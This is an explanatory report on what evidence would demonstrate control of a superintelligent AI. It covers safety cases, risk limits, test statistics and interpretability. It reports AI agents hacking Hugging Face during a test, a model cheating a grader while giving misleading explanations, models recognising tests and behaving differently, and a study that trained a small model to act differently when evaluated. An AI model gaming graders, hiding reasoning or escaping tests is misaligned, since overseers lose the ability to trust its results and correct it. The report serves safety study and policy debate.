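# Can control of a smarter-than-human AI be demonstrated? The evidence it would take, and how a conditional ban could be lifted

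## What does it mean to demonstrate that a smarter-than-human AI is under control?

Superintelligence means an AI system that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, though several large AI companies say they intend to. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released a thirty-word open letter called the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Before anyone lifts it, they want a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". A ban that states what someone must show before it ends is a conditional ban.

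The signers include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon (O'Brien 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). About 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. By June 2026 the institute counted 134,015 signers.

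The letter names scientists and the public as judges but does not specify what evidence would satisfy its first condition. Scientists could reach a consensus on good evidence or bad. The signers' own comments, collected by Hardin in the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, point to quite different standards. Russell called the letter a proposal to require "adequate safety measures". Bengio wanted systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a far stronger demand that no aircraft or medicine meets. The two documents also define superintelligence slightly differently. In the letter's preamble, it beats all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks; in the press release, at "most". A system that surpassed everyone in mathematics, programming and law but was mediocre at running a company might therefore be banned under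 the press release's wording but not the letter's.

Later texts from the same circle repeat the demand without filling the gap. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) changes one word of the condition, requiring a consensus that superintelligence "can" be developed safely, where the 2025 letter has "will". That is easier to meet, because showing that a safe method exists doesn't require showing that a particular company will follow it under commercial pressure. In September 2026 the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, went further in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asking for licensing rules that would require companies to guarantee control both before development and before release. The rest of this report examines what exactly such a guarantee would cover and what grounds there could be for giving it.

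### Why nobody can read the answer off the program

In ordinary software, an inspector can check whether a programmer has written a line of code that halts the program when someone presses stop. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which have no such line.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Text goes in as numbers. The network multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple function (a common one turns negative values into zero) and sends the output on to the next layer, where the same thing happens again. Large models have many billions of weights, and no person chooses them. They start out random. A training program then feeds in an example, such as a passage with the next word hidden, and computes a single number, the loss L, which measures how far the network's output was from the right answer. It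 shifts every weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. After an enormous number of such steps the network predicts text well. Further rounds of training reward outputs that people or automatic graders score highly, and these turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and carries out long tasks on a computer.

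Developers write the training program, pick the examples and define the score, but the network's behaviour comes from the weights that training produces. A good score doesn't show what the network will do in other situations, because many different settings of the weights can do equally well on the same examples and then behave differently on a new one. For example, if little was ever at stake in training, two networks could both halt on every stop order there, even though one would halt on any stop order and the other only when little is at stake. Their training records would be identical, so telling them apart would require evidence from another source.

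### Control, alignment and thresholds

Control means that people can direct, correct and stop a system, and that the system does not act to prevent this. Alignment means that the system's own aims and dispositions match what its developers or users intend. Either can exist without the other. A model that flatters its users and cheats on programming tasks is misaligned, yet its developers may be able to retrain it or switch it off without meeting any resistance. Conversely, a system with admirable aims might run in so many places that nobody could stop it, and then everything would hang on the aims being as admirable as people thought. (Some researchers reserve the phrase "AI control" for restraints that hold even against a model working to defeat them. The public statements use the word in the broader sense.)

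*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* describes control as the "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override" AI systems. A law can grant the authority, but showing that people have the capacity takes evidence. The declaration also calls for every powerful system to have an off-switch, which is sensible, but having a switch doesn't show that pressing it would stop everything the system had set in motion. Even a perfectly controllable system could be unsafe, because it would do harm if its controller ordered it to.

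Much of the policy debate is about thresholds, a word used for two different things. One is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a law or company policy requires extra safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. In its stock-market filing of autumn 2026, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the definition, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models.

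A safety threshold is a level of risk below which people may build or use a system. The next section discusses how low it should be. When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer must provide more evidence about risk, because the crossing doesn't show how large the risk is. A company could measure precisely that its model is capable enough to be dangerous and still not know whether the risk is below the safety threshold. The 22 leaders who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of Finland published, want an international institution that convenes states once models cross capability thresholds, but they don't specify a level of risk.

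### Turning "this system is controllable" into a claim

Engineers in other dangerous fields have long worked with claims of this kind. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The international standard on assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), treats limitations, duration and uncertainty as part of describing any property of a system. Together, they imply that a checkable safety claim has to specify the system, its setting, the harm, how likely that harm is, over what period, and with what confidence.

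In a claim that "this system" is under control, "this system" must mean one particular set of weights and everything around them, including the standing instructions, the tools the model can use, and the filters and monitors. If the developer trains the model further or gives it a web browser, the old claim describes a system that is no longer in use.

Calling an AI controllable can be a modest or an enormous claim, depending on the setting. The claim is modest for a system in a sealed data centre with ten trained operators, but enormous for one on the open internet with a hundred million users, some of whom are trying hard to make it misbehave.

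"Controllable" describes success, but an evaluator also needs to know what counts as failure. Control might be said to fail if any copy of the system is still running a minute after an authorised person orders it to stop, or if the system does anything that makes such an order less likely to be given or to work, such as copying itself elsewhere, disabling a log or misleading an operator.

A likelihood of failure means little unless the period it covers is stated. In an example from *Safety Cases*, a set of lecture slides (Kelly, 2011), a failure rate of 0.00115 per hour over five hours of exposure gives a probability of 0.00575, or a little over half a percent. At the same rate, a machine that ran continuously for a year would fail about ten times. AI systems run continuously and in many copies, so the probability of failure per conversation or per task can sound reassuring even when some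 failure is nearly certain.

People often confuse the likelihood in a claim, which describes the system, with confidence, a separate number that reflects how much the evaluators have learned about it. Suppose operators hold 20 independent stop drills and the system halts every time. The observed failure rate is zero, but a system that fails one time in ten would still pass all 20 drills about 12% of the time.

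With invented details, the finished claim might read:

> The model has weights W and runs with the tools and monitors listed in document D, in up to 5,000 copies inside the developer's own data centres, with no outside network access. The evaluators are 95% confident that, under these conditions, the probability that it will fail to halt, or obstruct an authorised order to halt, at any time in its first year of use is below p.

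This is much narrower than what the Statement's signers have in mind. But somebody could set out to show that it is false.

Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, disagreed about whether this is the right kind of claim to ask for in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate hosted by Liron Shapira. Tegmark argued that a company should have to demonstrate to independent experts that it can keep a very powerful system under control, and should come back later if it can't. Ball replied that regulators don't generally ask anyone to prove a negative. He said aviation authorities require affirmative statements about a plane's parts, such as that a turbine's material meets a certain technical standard, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. Tegmark answered that makers also have to show the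 high-level result, such as average flight hours between failures. Ball then asked what the affirmative statements could be for systems that are "by their very nature extremely general".

A claim that includes a probability partly answers Ball's first point, because it limits how likely a failure is without saying that failure is impossible. The second point is harder to answer, because nobody can list every setting for a system that can take on almost any task a person can, or every way it could fail. A turbine blade, by comparison, has one job, and engineers know how it cracks. The developer can either narrow the claim until it covers little of what customers would pay for, or keep the range of settings broad and look for evidence that holds in situations no one has thought of.

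### Demonstrated or merely asserted

A fully specified claim that an AI is under control is still only an assertion if the developer offers no evidence for it. The claim is demonstrated when it rests on evidence that an independent party can check, that could have contradicted it, and that bears on the actual system.

Outside checking matters because, as Kelly notes, developers know more about their products than regulators do. Kelly proposes making developers state the assumptions and judgements implicit in their evidence. In the call published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders ask for qualified evaluators with "sufficient access to assess risks". That access matters because an evaluator who sees only a company's summary of its tests cannot check the tests themselves.

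The requirement that evidence could have come out the other way has a precise form. By Bayes' rule, a result E changes the odds that a system is controllable by the factor

P(E if the system is controllable) / P(E if it is not)

Suppose an evaluator starts at even odds that a system is controllable, and controllable systems pass a test 99% of the time. If uncontrollable systems pass it 9% of the time, a pass moves the odds to 11 to 1. If they pass it 90% of the time, a pass moves the odds only to 1.1 to 1, so the test provides little evidence. Asking a model whether it would accept shutdown is a test of the second kind, because an uncontrollable model can easily say yes too.

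The way people gather evidence can also weaken it. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Richard Hawkins (2025) lists two persistent weaknesses of safety cases in established industries: confirmation bias and writing the case only after the design is finished. Hawkins warns that cases written this late tend to become "shelf-ware", and proposes making the people who write a safety case look for ways the system may not be safe. Confirmation bias could also affect AI developers, who have at least as much reason as jet engine makers to want their systems judged safe.

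The evidence must also apply to the system whose control is being demonstrated. Results from last year's model, or from the current model without its tools, may be accurate and checkable, but they are about a different system. They count only with an argument that they also apply to the system in question, and that argument needs its own evidence.

### When the system is more able than its examiners

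Everything so far would apply to a power station. Two further difficulties come with greater-than-human ability.

One is that the evaluator may not understand what the system is doing. Kelly's imbalance is between regulator and developer, and somebody at the developer usually understands the engine. Perhaps nobody would understand what a superintelligence was doing. If it rewrote a bank's software in ways no engineer could follow, reviewers could see that payments still went through but be unable to tell whether some change deep in the code had also created a backdoor. A computer can check a fully formal mathematical proof line by line, however strange its ideas, but most actions in the world can't be checked that way.

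The other is that the system may influence the evidence. A bridge carries its load the same way whether or not an inspector is standing under it, but a model may be able to distinguish a test from real use (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and behave differently in each. Greater ability raises the denominator of the ratio above, because an uncontrollable system that can recognise a test passes nearly as often as a controllable one. Passing then provides little evidence of control just when the stakes are highest.

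Milder forms of the problem have already appeared. The leaders' call mentions capable AI systems getting round testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. Aguirre points to the summer of 2026, when AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. These systems were not superintelligent, and breaking out of a test is different from faking a good result inside one, but evaluators can't assume that a test will contain the system being tested.

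### The kinds of evidence on offer

Researchers and developers have proposed several ways to get evidence that would survive these difficulties:

- Testing: evaluators give the model tasks, temptations and stop orders, and record what it does.
- Interpretability: researchers examine the model's internal computations to explain its behaviour, which might reveal what a test misses.
- Mathematical proof: a proof shows that the system meets a specification, an exact statement of what it must or must not do, given a world model, a mathematical description of how its actions affect its surroundings.
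- Scalable oversight: weaker people or systems supervise a stronger one, for example by checking its work in small pieces.
- Corrigible design: developers try to build in corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown, so that there is less to show afterwards.
- Advance evidence: researchers study smaller or earlier systems and argue that the findings will hold for one that doesn't exist yet.
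- The safety case: developers combine whatever they have from the other methods into a single argument about one system in one setting, and outsiders try to break it.

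## How low would the risk have to be?

Anyone who claims that an AI system is under control has to say how likely a failure is, and somebody then has to decide whether that is low enough. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors have made such decisions for decades. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) takes two of the regulators' figures as a model for AI. These are a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour for aircraft and a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactors. The paper describes both as US requirements, but neither is a legal requirement, and the aviation figure isn't a standard for aircraft.

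### The figures for aircraft and reactors

The aviation number comes from *Aviation Safety* (2023), a progress report by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The FAA aimed to keep general aviation (roughly, civil flying outside the airlines) to at most 0.94 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. This was a target for the agency's own programmes. Its separate target for airlines was 4.9 deaths per 100 million people on board. A later edition lists targets for September 2025 of 0.92 for general aviation and 4.4 for airlines.

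Airliner manufacturers face a far stricter limit. US rules require any catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the plane, to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how manufacturers can show compliance, puts this at a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The limit applies separately to each such condition.

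It goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all of Concorde's catastrophic system failures together to stay below one in 10 million. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that there were no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

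1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

One of the best-known numbers in safety engineering therefore rests on a rough estimate and a convenient round number. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe, but doesn't let manufacturers rely on it alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely, and a calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

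For reactors, Engels and colleagues cite Travers (2001), *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, a staff proposal to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) which says that the safety goals "are not limits, but goals". The commissioners declined to issue even that text, according to Vietti-Cook (2001), *Staff Requirements*. Their position on the number itself dates from 1990, when they called a core damage probability below one in 10,000 per year of operation a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" and added that such objectives "are not to be imposed as requirements themselves", according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The commission uses its safety goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole are good enough, not to decide whether a particular plant may run. A ban on superintelligence that ended when somebody showed a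 risk below some number would make that number a condition for going ahead, and the NRC has deliberately avoided using its own number that way.

Core damage need not hurt anyone outside the plant, because a containment building surrounds the reactor. For accidents that do reach the public, the NRC proposed a guideline of one in a million per reactor-year for a "large release" of radioactive material. Its staff then spent several years trying to define a large release and gave up in 1993. "Loss of control" could easily be as hard to define.

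### How regulators justify a number

Every such figure rests on the idea that people may tolerate a risk without approving of the harm. As Travers put it, "We are discussing acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths." In 1980 the NRC's expert advisory committee proposed two numbers for each hazard, an upper limit that would rule a plant out and a lower goal. Even a plant that met both would have to make further improvements if they were cheap enough. The committee suggested spending up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to avert an early death.

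This last idea, that operators should keep risk "as low as reasonably achievable", has also governed American radiation protection for 50 years. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the NRC now wants to drop this principle but keep the dose limits. The level of risk that counts as tolerable is partly a political choice, which governments can revise when they want more of the technology.

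A regulator can also compare the new risk with the risks people already live with. Under the NRC's 1986 policy, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for an average person living within a mile of the site. If accidents kill about one American in 2,000 each year, the limit for the added risk is one in 2 million per year. The commission reasoned that at this level people would have no special cause for concern about living near a plant.

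The same 0.1% would mean something different for superintelligence, because the NRC's objective limits the risk to each individual regardless of how many people are exposed. Few people live within a mile of a reactor. If a superintelligence killed everyone, each person's risk of dying would equal the risk of extinction, so a limit of one in 2 million per year would permit an average of about 4,000 deaths a year worldwide. That average would represent a small chance each year of everyone dying at once, with no survivors to recover.

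The 1980 committee proposed giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people together, with a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2. Used as an exponent on the number of deaths, this makes one accident that kills 1,000 people count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. Applied to 8 billion deaths, a scale well beyond anything the committee had in mind, it would tighten the limit from one in 2 million to roughly one in 200 million.

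### Limits proposed for AI, and what experts expect

Stuart Russell has proposed a similar limit on the risk of human extinction, about one in 100 million per year. This is 10,000 times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage and 100 times stricter than its guideline for a large release. Like the regulators' numbers, it is ultimately a judgement about what people ought to tolerate, and the only argument for it seems to me to be the difference in stakes.

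Other researchers have been more reluctant to name a figure. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that companies decide how much risk they would accept, use that to set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on those thresholds. They argue that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably enough to act on the estimates directly. This is sensible, but the difficulty then lies in working out which capability threshold matches an acceptable level of risk. Unless a company publishes its reasoning for that step, outsiders can't tell what level of risk a given capability threshold implies.

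Most expert estimates of the risk of catastrophe are far above these limits. Engels and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the risk at 10% to 20%, that Geoffrey Hinton thinks it is high enough that loss of control is the default outcome, and that Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, considers it negligible. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

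These people were not all estimating the same event, or over the same period. Still, 10% spread over ten years is about 1% a year, a million times Russell's limit, and agreeing on the event and period would not close a gap that large. LeCun could accept Russell's limit and believe that AI already meets it. The disagreement is therefore much more about the size of the risk than about the acceptable limit.

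### How a small risk adds up

Engels and colleagues call the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a possibly apocryphal story, Compton supported the first nuclear test because the estimated chance that it would ignite the atmosphere was small enough.

One such probability covers one risky event, for example handing the supervision of a new system to the previous one. If these events recur, people keep control only by keeping it every time, so the probabilities multiply. With p as the risk per event and T as the time between events, the chance of still having control after time t is

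P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/T)

With one event a month, ten years contain 120 events. At a risk of 1% each, the chance of still having control at the end is 0.99^120, or about 30%. The paper also defines a control half-life, the time after which that chance has fallen to one half:

t½ = T × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

| Risk per month | Chance of still having control after ten years | Control half-life |
|---|---|---|
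| 1% | 30% | 5.7 years |
| 0.1% | 89% | 58 years |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 99% | 578 years |

The time between events matters as much as the risk of each. If the risk is one in 10,000 per day instead of per month, the chance of keeping control for ten years drops from 99% to 69%. A law that made developers wait longer between risky steps would therefore reduce the total risk even if no single step became safer. Even the bottom row of the table amounts to a risk of about one in 830 per year. If losing control meant extinction, that would be about 120,000 times Russell's limit.

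The formula assumes that p stays the same and that the events are independent, but either assumption may be wrong. If developers learned enough to halve the risk every month, starting from 1%, the chance of keeping control would never fall below 98%. Or suppose there is a 1% chance that the control method has a fatal flaw, which would make it fail in the first month, and that otherwise the method always works. The first month is then as dangerous as in the top row of the table, but the chance of still having control after ten years is 99% instead of 30%. More capable systems could also increase p, which would make the formula too optimistic. To know which case applies, evaluators would need evidence about why control fails, as well as how often.

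### Can anyone measure a risk like this?

Critics can fairly object that p is just an opinion in numerical form, because losing control of a first superintelligence is a unique event, with no observed frequency to base a probability on. Airliner accident rates, by contrast, are based on accidents counted over a great many flight hours.

The survey by Grace and colleagues gives some support to people who distrust numerical estimates of AI risk. When the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control AI, the median answer was 10%, twice the median for such an outcome from AI in general, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but if the estimates can double with the wording, they aren't measurements of the risk.

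Regulators have run into the same limit. The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rule because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate the odds. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The NRC's safety goals leave out sabotage, for which Travers saw "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk". This exclusion matters for AI because a system working against its overseers is more like a saboteur than a mechanical failure.

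Yet a government that lets a company build superintelligence has judged the risk to be low enough, even if it never gives a number. In 1987 the NRC's advisers conceded that risk analysts have a "fundamental inability" to calculate precise values, but still thought that regulators would decide more consistently with the numbers than without them.

Some unique events also have parts that people can measure. Reactor engineers had few severe accidents to count, so from the 1970s they estimated the risk from the failure rates of components. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 100. The yearly chance of losing all power is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. This holds only if the generators fail independently. If a flood knocks out both in one of every 1,000 power cuts, the risk rises elevenfold.

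An AI developer could do the same calculation for a monitoring program, a human reviewer and a network cut-off. If each fails one time in 100, independently, all three fail together one time in a million. But a system able to fool the monitor is probably better than average at fooling the reviewer, and if all three always fail together, the figure is one in 100. Evaluators can avoid guessing at the system's motives by assuming that it always tries to escape and bounding the chance that it succeeds. This might produce a useful bound for a present-day model in a sealed data centre, but for a superintelligence, evaluators would have to bound the success of strategies they couldn't think of themselves.

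In structured expert judgement, organisers split the problem into narrower questions, put them to many experts separately, and give more weight to those who do well on questions with known answers. This catches careless errors and gives the participants a track record, but it doesn't necessarily produce agreement. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Ezra Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and forecasters with excellent records gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. A good record on questions that resolve within a year or two also doesn't show that anyone can tell a risk of one in a million from one in 100 million. The method is useful for finding out where experts disagree and what might change their minds, but it can't show that a limit like Russell's has been met.

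A regulator could instead set limits on precursors, the lesser failures that would come before a loss of control. The NRC similarly uses core damage as a stand-in for deaths. For AI, the precursors might include disabling a log, hiding an action from a monitor or gaining unauthorised access to another computer. Evaluators can count these, and a law could suspend a system's use when the count went too high. However, confirming a very low rate takes a very large number of tests.

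Evaluators must estimate the risk by multiplying the rate of precursors by the chance that one of them leads to a loss of control. Reactor engineers can study how a containment building behaves under pressure, but nobody has a comparable basis for estimating that chance for a superintelligence. The measured rate also includes only the attempts that somebody notices. A high rate would be a good reason to refuse permission, but a rate of zero could mean either that the system never tries to escape its overseers or that it hides its attempts well.

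## Can testing show that a system is safe?

The most direct way to find out whether a system obeys its operators is to test it. A record without failures is stronger evidence if there were many trials and if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. The simplest case to start with is a passive system such as a valve, which has a fixed chance of failing each time and cannot detect whether it is being tested.

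### The rule of three

Suppose the system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, evaluators need enough trials that a system failing at rate p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Statisticians call it the rule of three. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000, evaluators need about 3,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total.

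For a system that runs continuously, each hour of operation counts as a trial. Showing that its failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, the FAA's figure for a catastrophic failure condition, would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Showing that it meets Russell's proposed limit of one in 100 million per year would take 300 million failure-free years.

An AI developer can test many copies at once, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose 5,000 copies run for a year, or about 44 million hours in total, without a failure. This gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 15 million per hour. But if the developer then deploys those copies for another year, the evidence is still compatible with about three failures in that time. To show with the same confidence that the expected number of failures in that year is below 0.01, the developer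 would have to test 1.5 million copies for a year without a failure. Even then, all the copies run during the same year. If some news event would trigger a failure but hasn't happened yet, testing more copies won't reveal the failure.

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, worked through this problem for programs that fly aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one. Some engineers hoped to need less testing by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs and found that, to reach the required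 reliability, testers would have had to wait between 45,000 and 680,000 years for the last bug alone to appear.

They did find one encouraging case, a system that receives only one input a month. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing correspond to the same million years of use. Orders to stop an AI system are also rare, so a developer could perhaps run millions of stop drills. But the drills would have to resemble real stop orders, and somebody would have to check that each one had worked.

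Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for at least another 1,000 without failure. To justify even odds on a million failure-free hours after such a short test, the observer must essentially have believed beforehand that the program could run that long. A developer who claims a one-in-a-million failure rate based on a few thousand trials is therefore relying mostly on prior belief and needs to defend that belief.

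Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so developers have to run the repaired program for a long time to regain confidence in it. This is a serious problem for AI, because developers usually fix bad behaviour by further training, which can change a great many weights. The old version's clean trials may then no longer apply to the new one.

Computers have since become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that engineers could now simulate very long tests. But they thought the main doubt was now about the test equipment, including whatever determines whether an answer is correct. They preferred to be open about what remained unproven. A government could refuse to allow such a system, or accept a less strict requirement as a political decision about risk, without overstating the technical evidence.

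A model's explanations can mislead the person judging a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on programming tasks with tempting illegitimate shortcuts. The automatic grader flagged some cheating, but peralice at first blamed bugs in the grader because the model's explanations seemed so honest. Closer inspection showed that the grader was right. The model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. Adding trials doesn't correct a mistake like this, because a reviewer who is fooled by a certain kind of explanation will keep accepting it.

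### When the system recognises the test

The reasoning so far depends on each trial being a fair sample of real use. For AI systems this is doubtful, even if they don't recognize that they are being tested. Evaluators tend to use short, tidy tasks, whereas customers make strange requests, assign jobs that last for days and have the system deal with other companies' agents. Engineers can reduce this gap by drawing test cases from records of actual use. High-stakes situations are harder to sample, since nobody would give a system a real chance to take over a power grid to see what it did.

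Passing tests shows even less if the system can tell when it is being tested, because it may behave well only then. Suppose a model passes 10,000 trials without a failure. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.03%. Now suppose the model recognised 99% of the trials as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it acts elsewhere. Only about 100 trials are then evidence of how it acts when it thinks it is unobserved, and the bound weakens to 3%. To get back to 0.03%, evaluators would have to run a million trials. Making the tests harder to recognise, so that the model spotted 90% instead of 99%, would help as much as running ten times as many.

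This calculation is optimistic because evaluators usually don't know how many tests the model recognised. If it recognised all of them, the 10,000 trials put no limit on the failure rate in use.

### Two systems that no test can tell apart

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turned this worry into a theorem. It says that two systems can behave identically in every test an evaluator runs and differ afterwards, so that no amount of analysis of the test results could reveal which one the evaluator has. The theorem has three assumptions:

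- The evaluator sees only behaviour, and only in a finite set of situations.
- The systems under consideration include some that can respond to cues about whether they are being tested.
- Among them are two that behave identically in all the tested situations and differently in others.

The proof is short. The probability of any test record depends only on what the evaluator does and how the system responds. The evaluator does the same with both systems, and by assumption both respond with the same probabilities, so each possible record is as likely from one system as from the other. Any rule that passes or fails a system based on its record will therefore pass both equally often.

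A critic could fairly call this close to a tautology, because the third assumption is that two such systems exist. Much the same could be said of a pocket calculator tested on a finite list of sums, yet nobody worries that it will start getting sums wrong once the testing ends. The real disagreement is over whether training is likely to produce a system that behaves well only in tests, which the theorem does not address.

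In the first of Santos-Grueiro's two illustrations, simulated agents cross a small grid with a bridge over lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in use. One agent always steers away from the lava. The other takes the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. Over 100,000 runs each, the first agent failed in 0.009% of tests and the second in 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%. The test results would have justified 95% confidence that the second agent's failure rate was below 0.015%.

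The second illustration is a real language model, Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B. Santos-Grueiro used about 1,500 examples to train it to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. It then chose correctly on every new prompt. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, mostly because it stopped producing a valid label. A more capable model would probably understand the new wording. The experiment shows that a developer can deliberately build such a switch with few examples, which is some evidence against the idea that neural networks can't easily learn one. It doesn't show that ordinary training creates such switches by accident.

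Each assumption suggests a way to avoid the problem. A system with very few possible inputs, such as a simple traffic-light controller, can be tested on all of them. A developer could in principle restrict an AI to inputs on which it had passed tests, but that would remove nearly everything that makes it useful.

Evaluators could also try to remove the cues. Santos-Grueiro shows that the gap between behaviour in tests and in use is limited by how much the cues reveal:

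gap ≤ √(2 × I)

Here the gap is the largest possible difference in the probability of any action, and I is the information, in bits, that the cues carry about whether the situation is a test. One bit would be enough to identify a test with certainty. If the cues carry no information, the gap must be zero and the ordinary statistics apply again. But 0.01 of a bit allows a gap of up to 14 percentage points, and to guarantee a gap below one in a million, evaluators would have to reduce the information to half a trillionth of a bit. The formula gives the worst case, and a real model might ignore cues it could have used. Still, nobody could measure such a small amount of information, so removing cues can make tests more informative but can't support the kind of limit that Russell has in mind.

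A developer might leave the cues in place and train the model not to respond to them. In a second paper, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) penalised models during training whenever a small program could detect from their internal activity whether they were being tested. This reduced the bad behaviour that depended on such cues, with no measurable loss of usefulness. But in some models the information remained readable even after the behaviour had gone, and in some the behaviour came back as the penalty increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes such behaviour harder to sustain but does not rule it out, and recommends adding evidence from inside the model, which the next section examines.

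### How often current models recognise tests

Developers have reported evaluation awareness for more than a year, and in some cases it has deprived them of evidence. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame somebody for a crime. The model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic wrote that it did "not trust" the results to represent behaviour in similar real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

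Models don't always say so when they recognise a test, so counting their remarks gives only a minimum for how often they do. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that another model, Claude Sonnet 5, appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, judging by its internal activity, though with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. OpenAI studies a wider category it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how people will grade or oversee it. OpenAI warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in the chain of thought, the written working a model produces before it answers.

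The newest figures concern Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. For the safety report on Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that internal evidence of awareness was connected to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

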